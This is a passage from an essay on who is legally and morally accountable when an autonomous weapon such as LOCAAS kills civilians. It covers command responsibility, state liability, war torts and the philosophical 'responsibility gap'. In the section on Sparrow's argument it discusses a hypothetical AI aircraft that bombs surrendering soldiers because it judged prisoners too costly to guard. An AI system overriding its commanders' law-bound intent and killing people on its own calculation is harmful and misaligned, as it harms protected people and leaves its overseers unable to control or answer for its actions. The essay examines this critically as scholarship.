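How much a commander must have known to be liable for crimes depends on the court. The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute covered superiors who "had reason to know" of crimes. In the 2004 appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, the judges rejected a negligence standard and required information actually available to him that put him on notice of offences, as Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) recount in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. Article 28 of the Rome Statute is stricter with commanders, and judges at the International Criminal Court have read it as imposing a duty to seek out information about crimes.

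The map on the commander's desk was available to her, but it showed only a construction site and did not indicate an offence. It would be much stronger evidence against her if she also had a test report showing that LOCAAS mistakes cranes for launchers. Under Article 28, a prosecutor could also argue that she should have asked for such a report.

Malik and colleagues raise the problem that a system acting at machine speed may give its commander no warning before the harm occurs. They are writing about cyber weapons, but the point applies equally to LOCAAS, which may go from classifying a truck to destroying it in seconds. Human units often do give some warning, because soldiers who are about to commit atrocities may already have looted a village or ignored orders, and an attentive commander can notice.

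This objection to relying on command responsibility is strong for the first error of its kind but much weaker for the second, because the commander can learn from the first. Buchan and Tsagourias list other warnings that may come from outside the mission, including a misidentification in a training exercise, a technical report on faulty software or a news story. They would also hold it against a commander if she had not installed a software update that could have made the weapon more accurate.

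Jenks and Roff argue that AI-enabled weapons make the "should have known" standard impossible for commanders to meet. They want armed forces to train officers widely in when and where each system is safe to use, so that other commanders can judge whether a colleague acted reasonably. This is a good reason for the training, because a court has little to compare a defendant with if no officer has learned to ask what a weapon might mistake for a target. But "impossible" is too strong, since some of what a commander should know is about the place where the weapon is used rather than its software, and she can learn that from a map.

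### The Bemba appeal

In 2002 Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, sent his militia into the Central African Republic to help the country's president fight a rebellion. His men murdered, raped and looted. ICC trial judges convicted him under Article 28 in 2016. In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two, mainly because the majority thought the trial judges had wrongly found that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

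The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on a commander whose troops were in another country. A commander's duty depends on what she could actually do at the time, and she does not have to take every measure that someone can think of afterwards.

A LOCAAS commander without a data link might hope to benefit from the majority's reasoning, because once she has launched the weapon, she has even less power over it than Bemba had over his troops, to whom he could at least send orders. But she had far more power before launch, since Bemba could not fix the exact area in which each soldier would operate or make him stop after 30 minutes. A court that followed the majority would probably not blame her for failing to call off the weapon, but it could still ask why she did not choose a different search area.

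Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a commander whose cyber weapon is loose in an enemy network and likely to cause unlawful harm may have to warn the enemy. Similarly, the commander using LOCAAS might still be able to warn drivers by radio to leave the area, even after she loses contact with the weapon. This would also warn the launcher crews, so a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to expect her to give up the attack.

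The law on causation is also unclear. The trial judges held that it was enough if the crimes would not have happened had Bemba exercised control properly, but they did not treat this as the only possible test. One of them, and later the two dissenting judges on appeal, asked whether there was a high probability that proper control would have prevented the crimes. Two judges in the appeal majority said no causal link was needed.

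In the crane truck case, the result could depend on where the truck was going. If it was heading for the construction site, and the commander would have moved the box after seeing the site on the map, then her failure to check the map caused the death under any of these tests. If the truck was passing through to another town, checking the map might not have prevented the death.

### When the operator is the subordinate

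Command responsibility applies without being extended if a person under the commander's authority commits the crime. Suppose a sergeant operates LOCAAS, and everyone in the unit learns after the first strike that the weapon attacks crane trucks. A week later the sergeant launches it over a site crowded with crane trucks, virtually certain that it will hit one. He could be guilty under either treaty. The commander could also be liable if she should have known what he was about to do and could have stopped him.

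Spadaro uses a sequence like this to explain how liability could arise. The operator may have lacked the necessary state of mind during the first unlawful strike, in which case his superior is not liable for it either. But the strike puts both on notice. The superior may then have to withdraw the weapon until someone has reprogrammed it. If she ignores the problem while a subordinate knowingly commits a crime with the weapon, she can be convicted.

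This route still leaves a large gap. If the sergeant, like the commander, carelessly fails to think about the cranes before the second launch, he may have committed no crime for her to answer for. Greater autonomy could make this more common, since the less an operator knows about individual targets, the harder it is to prove that he meant to hit a civilian one. If the commander launches the weapon herself, there is no subordinate operator, so prosecutors must again prove her own intent.

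Zamani describes another proposal, by the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, to treat the weapon as an unwitting intermediary. Courts can already convict someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime, such as a man who gets an unsuspecting courier to deliver a bomb. The proposal would require that the commander had enough control over the circumstances and foresaw the likely result. It could cover an officer who uses a machine he knows will attack civilians, but not one who failed to foresee the attack because he never checked the map.

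### Discipline and loss of command

Armed forces can punish carelessness that is not a war crime. In the United States, a court-martial can convict an officer of dereliction of duty if she had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and neglected it. In the crane truck case, the prosecutor would not have to prove that the officer wanted to hit a civilian, or even that she foresaw it. The unread map, though weak evidence of a war crime, would be central evidence of dereliction. Bo and colleagues add that American laws on negligent killing could apply to some conduct in war, though soldiers are immune from prosecution for violence that complies with the law of armed conflict.

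Her superiors could also reprimand her or remove her from command without a trial. The captain of the Fitzgerald, for example, lost his command even though the Navy later dropped the criminal charges against him. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, says the importance of such administrative accountability has been overlooked. The legal scholar James Kraska argued in 2021 for a broad idea of "command accountability". In Spadaro's summary, this idea covers administrative and other non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility, and reflects how armed forces work in practice.

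The US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 shows the difference between violating the law of armed conflict and committing a war crime. A gunship crew fired on the hospital, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed at least 42 people. The US military's investigation concluded that some of those involved had violated the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because none of them knew they were attacking a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. Although people chose the target in Kunduz, much the same legal reasoning would apply if an autonomous weapon misidentified a hospital.

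Discipline is easier to impose than a criminal sentence, but also easier to avoid. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Scharf and Bazzy attribute the error to overreliance on data. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 also ended without discipline. Some of these decisions not to punish may have been right. But the victims' families had no say in them, and the senior officers who decide whether to punish a commander may have chosen the weapon or set the pace of her work.

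### The state's responsibility

The crane driver's family could seek redress from the commander's government instead. Under the rules of state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the conduct of the state. The state is therefore responsible for the commander's failure to check the map, even if it did not order the mistake and no one can convict her.

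The Lieber Institute post argues that a weapon's actions are hard to attribute to a state when the weapon behaves unpredictably. Malik and colleagues answer convincingly that courts ask whether a state had effective control over an operation when dealing with groups outside the government, such as rebels the state has armed. The question does not arise when a state's own military fields the weapon, because the state itself decided to use it.

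State responsibility also covers more kinds of fault than criminal law. Bo and colleagues note that it extends to omissions and to mistakes in developing or using a weapon. It could therefore cover a poorly written target library, or several small failures by different people, none serious enough to prosecute.

State responsibility still requires a breach. If the commander read the map, questioned her staff and took every feasible precaution, the truck's destruction may have been a lawful accident, and the state would owe the family nothing under these rules. Even if there was a breach, governments are often immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts, and the weapon's design and data may be secret.

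Victims' own government can sometimes press their claims. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, eight years after the attack, the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. The families were to receive $300,000 for each victim who had been earning a wage and $150,000 for each of the others.

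### War torts

Crootof proposes making states, rather than individual soldiers, liable for "war torts", so that compensation would depend less on proving that someone committed a crime. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligently injuring someone with a car, for which the person responsible has to pay damages. Crootof argues that international law needs something similar for unintended wrongs in war. Domestic tort law took its modern form when factories and railways began accidentally injuring people, and autonomous weapons might lead to war torts in the same way.

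Crootof's second article, *War Torts* (2022), applies the idea to war more broadly, starting from the fact that nobody is liable for civilian harm that is lawful but unintended. The broader version has an advantage, because if states had to pay only when an autonomous weapon killed a civilian, they would have a financial reason to use artillery instead, even where artillery would kill more people.

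In the crane truck case, the driver's family could receive compensation even if the commander had been careful. That seems fair, since it was the state, not the driver, that chose to accept the risk. If the commander had been careless, the family would not have to wait for compensation until her superiors decided whether to discipline her.

Paying damages might also encourage governments to buy safer weapons and set narrower limits, but the incentive could be small. Suppose one LOCAAS launch in 500 kills a civilian, and the state pays $300,000 for each death, the higher of the two sums in the Iranian settlement. The expected cost per launch is:

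$300,000 ÷ 500 = $600

That is far less than most guided weapons cost. A defence ministry could budget for it, and the commander would pay none of it herself. Compensation would help the driver's family, but it would give the commander little reason to look at the map next time unless her superiors also treated not reading it as a failure of command.

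## Moral blame, shared fault and the claim that no one is responsible

A commander who never looked at the map may escape every criminal charge, but few people would say she did nothing wrong. Some philosophers think more advanced weapons will create a "responsibility gap", in which the weapons cause deaths for which nobody deserves even moral blame.

### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.

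With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. The manufacturer describes what the machine will do, and anyone who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results as long as the machine behaves as described. Whoever lights a candle is responsible if it burns a house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and uses those records to choose its route. It drives into a hole, although the operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can point out that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle acted on data it collected after landing. Matthias concludes that neither had enough control to deserve blame. He expects such cases to become more common,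 because machines that learn by trial and error cannot avoid making mistakes.

He does not think people will give up such machines, so he wants morality and law to adapt. He later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

LOCAAS does not learn in this way. If its makers disclosed an error rate, an occasional strike on a crane truck is part of the behavior the manual describes. On Matthias's account of ordinary machines, whoever launched the weapon is responsible for that strike. Matthias's argument about learning machines fits the lieutenant in Sana'a better, because the lieutenant's weapon had learned in another war.

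### Sparrow's case against the weapons

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against using such weapons at all. He imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It has not misidentified them. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one here. His argument runs:

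1. To fight justly, an army must ensure that someone is justly responsible for the deaths it causes, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it has come to make choices they could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible, because her orders influence the weapon's choices but do not determine them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.

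Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons.

The first premise rests on respect. Sparrow thinks that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that families are entitled to know why their relatives died and who is responsible. He accepts that war produces accidental deaths for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a kind of weapon that typically produces them.

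Sparrow thinks a machine could be independent enough to excuse its commander without being responsible itself, and he compares it to a child soldier. Children make their own choices, so the adults who send them into battle do not control them. But children do not fully understand the moral meaning of what they do, so it would be wrong to punish them as adults. An army could still blame the officer who launched the machine, but Sparrow thinks this would punish her for choices she did not control. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer.

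Sparrow lists LOCAAS among the weapons of his day, but he accepts that existing autonomous weapons resemble other long-range weapons that may go astray. His argument gets stronger as machines become more autonomous, and soldiers still take it seriously. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a research paper by a US Army colonel, treats the responsibility gap as a primary concern.

### Does unpredictability excuse the commander?

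The third premise is the doubtful one. Sparrow considers the obvious reply that launching such a weapon is like firing long-range artillery. Some shells will land in the wrong place, and the officer who accepts that risk is responsible for the people they kill. He answers that a weapon that chooses its own targets is more than an inaccurate gun. Armies want it because it should find the right targets more reliably, and when it goes wrong, the error results from its own choice.

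This may be a real difference between the weapons, but it does not obviously excuse the commander. If she knows roughly how often the weapon goes wrong, and in what ways, she is choosing a risk just as the artillery officer does, and she deserves blame if that risk was plainly not worth taking. If she knows that she has no idea what the weapon might do, launching it near civilians is reckless, because its unpredictability is a reason not to launch it.

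Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it is no guarantee against a machine's errors. But nobody needs a guarantee to be responsible for a gamble.

The commander has a good excuse if she had strong reasons to think she understood the weapon but was mistaken. She can make this mistake especially with a machine that keeps learning after its tests, but also with a well-trained soldier who suddenly loses control.

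The child soldier comparison counts against Sparrow's argument. If an officer gave rifles to ten-year-olds and sent them into a village, where they shot a family, he could not excuse himself by saying that he had no control over them. His wrong was to send armed people he could not control and who did not understand what they were doing. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to use children under 15 to fight.

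Sparrow could reply that the officer is to blame for sending the children, but not for murdering the family.

### Blame for the order and blame for the death

Sparrow's critics have tried to connect the order to the death in different ways. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, appeals to the chain of command, which divides responsibility among people at different levels and limits how freely each can act. He argues that if a weapon operates inside that system, its creators and their civilian and military superiors are responsible for its actions. This usefully corrects Sparrow, who considers the candidates one at a time and could overlook several people who are each partly at fault. But blame can be shared only if someone is at fault, and an inquiry that uses the chain of command to decide whom to question can still find that everyone took proper care.

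Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the claim that commanders lack control. On his definition, an officer controls an outcome if there is an order she could give such that:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in every relevantly similar situation
- if she did not give it, the outcome would occur in none of them

The commander does not control the strike on the crane truck in this sense, because if she repeated the launch under similar conditions, LOCAAS would usually attack something else or find nothing. But she controls the broader outcome that the weapon goes out and attacks some target or none. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer is obviously responsible, even though he does not control which captive dies. Good intentions do not remove responsibility either. A mountain rescue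 commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber must answer for taking the risk if both the climber and a ranger die, even if she was right to take it.

Himmelreich's argument shows that the commander is answerable for the launch, but it shows less about blame. The outcome "some target or none" covers everything that could follow a launch, so a commander who studied the area for an hour has no more control over it than one who launched blindly. They differ in what they knew or should have found out, and Himmelreich deliberately treats knowledge as a separate question. His argument also applies only to officers who had a real choice not to launch.

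In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman asks who takes the blame that would normally belong to the person who pulled the trigger. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman argues that Green's superiors deserved blame for leaving him in a position to kill, but that this did not make Green any less guilty.

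Schieman thinks commanders have the same duty to judge what a machine is fit to do. Officers who used CAPTOR mines could meet it by choosing where and when to lay them. He suggests treating more capable machines somewhat like teenagers, whom the law allows to do some of the things adults can do but not others. He thinks commanders should estimate cautiously what these machines can do and guard above all against the worst mistakes.

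Sparrow objects that this is unfair to commanders, and Schieman answers "so much the worse for fairness". This reply is convincing about answerability, which officers accept along with command, but much less convincing about culpability, because high rank does not make someone deserve blame for something she could not have prevented. Green's superiors had repeated warnings, unlike a commander whose weapon gave no sign of trouble.

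Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A general who did this could hardly refuse to explain a bad strike, and he might have to resign over it. But accepting responsibility would not make him guilty, just as a father who offers to go to prison for his son's theft does not become a thief.

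On Himmelreich's definition, there is a responsibility gap only if nobody is responsible for what the machine did and a human who had done the same thing would have been. Heller's point about honest mistakes applies to blame as well, so there is no gap when LOCAAS hits a crane truck that a careful gunner could also have mistaken for a launcher. Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers is different, because a human who killed them would be a murderer. If a machine did this without warning, after everyone had taken proper care, nobody would bear the share of the blame that a human soldier would have borne. The commander could still give the families the explanation that Sparrow thinks they deserve, but that would not replace a murderer's guilt.

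This is a good reason to be very wary of machines that form their own aims, but it does little to justify rejecting LOCAAS.

### How far a commander may rely on others

Most commanders did not design, test or approve the weapons they use. *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks* (Bain, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, under which personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using these systems. A commander can therefore expect other people to have done their jobs, but should still check for obvious faults. Similarly, a pilot relies on mechanics to maintain the engine, but she inspects the aircraft before each flight and doesn't take off if it is leaking oil.

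| Who | What they owe | What the commander can usually trust | What should make her doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | A weapon that does what they describe, and honesty about its limits | The description of how it selects targets | It behaves differently in training, or someone has changed the software |
| Testers | Realistic trials and a full account of the failures | The error rate, in conditions like those of the tests | Her area has different traffic, terrain or weather |
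| Legal reviewers | A judgment on whether, and for what uses, the weapon is lawful | That the weapon is not unlawful in itself | She plans a use that they did not consider |
| Approving officials | A decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable | That the risk is acceptable for the approved missions | They waived part of the review, or new failures have come to light |

Often a commander only has to compare a system's certification with the setting where it will be used. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, describes an algorithm trained in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile. In the countryside, the same behaviour may be ordinary civilian life. The algorithm works as certified, and Filler attributes the failure to the person who relied on the certificate without considering the setting.

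He also argues that a commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. It is fair to expect her to know when the system is reliable. If even its designers cannot explain why it is reliable, she may be unable to either, but she then has a reason to use it only in conditions very close to those it was tested in.

Designers can make a commander's task much easier. *Command Responsibility* (2021) proposes that they build autonomous weapons so that commanders can understand the weapons' capabilities and limits, restrict at least where and when they operate, and investigate unexpected actions.

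### A flawed report and an ignored warning

Suppose testers put 1,000 civilian heavy vehicles in front of LOCAAS, and it attacks 32 of them, including 30 cranes. The chief tester is under pressure to finish, so he labels the 30 crane trials as sensor faults and leaves them out. He then reports an error rate of two in 970, or about 0.2 per cent, when the real rate was 3.2 per cent.

The first commander reads the report and checks that the tests took place in farmland like hers. She asks the program office about cranes and hears that they caused no trouble. She also draws the box to avoid the only construction site on the map. She expects the weapon to pass about ten heavy civilian vehicles if it does not find a launcher first, which would give about a 2 per cent chance of a wrong attack:

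1 − (968/970)^10 ≈ 0.02

The launchers are about to fire on a town, so she reasonably accepts that risk. The real chance is 28 per cent:

1 − (968/1000)^10 ≈ 0.28

The weapon destroys a crane truck on a farm road and kills the driver. The chief tester deserves blame, but the commander does not, because she could not have known about the missing trials and she asked the question that should have exposed them.

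The second commander has read the same report. But three days earlier, his sergeant told him that in an exercise the weapon had locked on to a parked crane twice in 20 passes. If the reported error rate applied to cranes, that would happen in fewer than one in 1,000 such exercises. He can see that something is wrong without doing the calculation. He could call the program office, or move the box off the farm road and give up a small part of the search. He does neither, and his weapon kills the driver of a crane truck on the same road.

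The chief tester did the same wrong in both cases, and it contributed to both deaths. It misled the first commander even though she was careful, but the second commander ignored a warning that should have made him distrust the report. The tester's fault does nothing to excuse the second commander for that.

One person is not less to blame because someone else is also at fault. If a mechanic forgets to repair a car's brakes and the driver ignores the warning light, each is fully to blame for their own neglect. A court might divide the compensation between them because the victim's loss is a fixed sum, but that division settles their liability rather than their culpability.

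Another person's fault can still reduce a commander's blame if it changes what the commander could reasonably know. Suppose the second commander had called the program office, and an engineer he had good reason to trust had wrongly told him that the exercise used old software. The commander would then deserve much less blame, and perhaps none, because he had followed up on the warning and received a credible answer.

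Sharing responsibility can also make it harder to see. As a Just Security article on human control notes, no single actor bears all of it. But Filler warns that when many people each handle a small technical step, they may all come to see themselves as technicians rather than as people responsible for a death. He wants armed forces to be able to identify who accepted each risk and took each shortcut. The 30 discarded trials were all cranes, and somebody might have asked why if an official had been required to sign for them.

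### What a blameless commander still owes

The first commander did nothing wrong, but it would be disturbing if she shrugged and ordered the next launch. To explain why, Filler draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer. Leaders sometimes have to do harm to prevent something worse, and even when they are right, they carry a "moral remainder" that they cannot escape. Filler fears that AI will become a "moral car wash" that lets leaders feel that a technical process authorised the violence and that it was not really theirs. He applies the same idea to a commander who rejects a more accurate AI system to keep her hands clean, because she accepts avoidable deaths.

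Walzer's idea does not fit the first commander perfectly, because his leader does harm knowingly and she only took a small risk of it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a closer case, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of the driver if he felt no worse about it than a passer-by. Filler treats guilt as a sign that a leader takes responsibility seriously, but it seems unfair to want the commander to believe that she did wrong when she did not. What she owes is more practical:

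- **Explanation.** She should give an honest account of why she ordered the launch, and the driver's family should receive it.
- **Inquiry.** She should report the strike, preserve the evidence and press the program office for the raw test data.
- **Repair.** She should support an apology and compensation, warn other units about cranes, and keep the weapon away from them until someone has found the cause.

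Compensation should come from the state. Matthias points out that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and Crootof's war torts would apply a similar idea to armed conflict.

*Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (Oxford Political Review, 2026) reports that a claims commission awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries caused by landmines in its war with Eritrea. The case is a partial precedent, since the commission did not accept that the lack of human control when the mines exploded ended responsibility. But it based the award on Eritrea's legal fault, so the case is weak evidence that a state must pay when everyone was careful.

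### Machine records as evidence

Filler thinks AI could make it easier to hold commanders to account. It has always been hard to reconstruct how people made decisions under stress, whereas a machine can log the information it processed and the options it discarded. He distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result. On his view, an audit trail provides evidence about what a commander did but does not clear her.

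The Vincennes case supports him, because investigators used the ship's recorded data to correct the crew's account of the airliner's path. Investigators can also test software in a way they can't test a human witness. If they have the exact program and the sensor data, they can rerun the decision, changing one detail at a time to find what made the difference.

But a log might record that a weapon gave the truck a 94 per cent chance of being a launcher without recording why. Matthias explains that people can only find out what a neural network has learned by testing it. If the weapon keeps learning in use, investigators can't rerun the decision unless someone saved the program as it was at that moment. LOCAAS destroys any log it carries unless it transmits the data first. Armed forces can also withhold records, as the Pentagon has done with its findings on the school in Minab.

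Filler is right that machine records can make accountability clearer, as long as engineers design weapons to keep them and independent investigators can see them. But these records would not be enough in the two invented cases, where the weapons' logs could be identical. An inquiry would have to learn about the sergeant's warning to tell the careful commander from the careless one, and it would need the 30 trials the chief tester left out to discover what he did.
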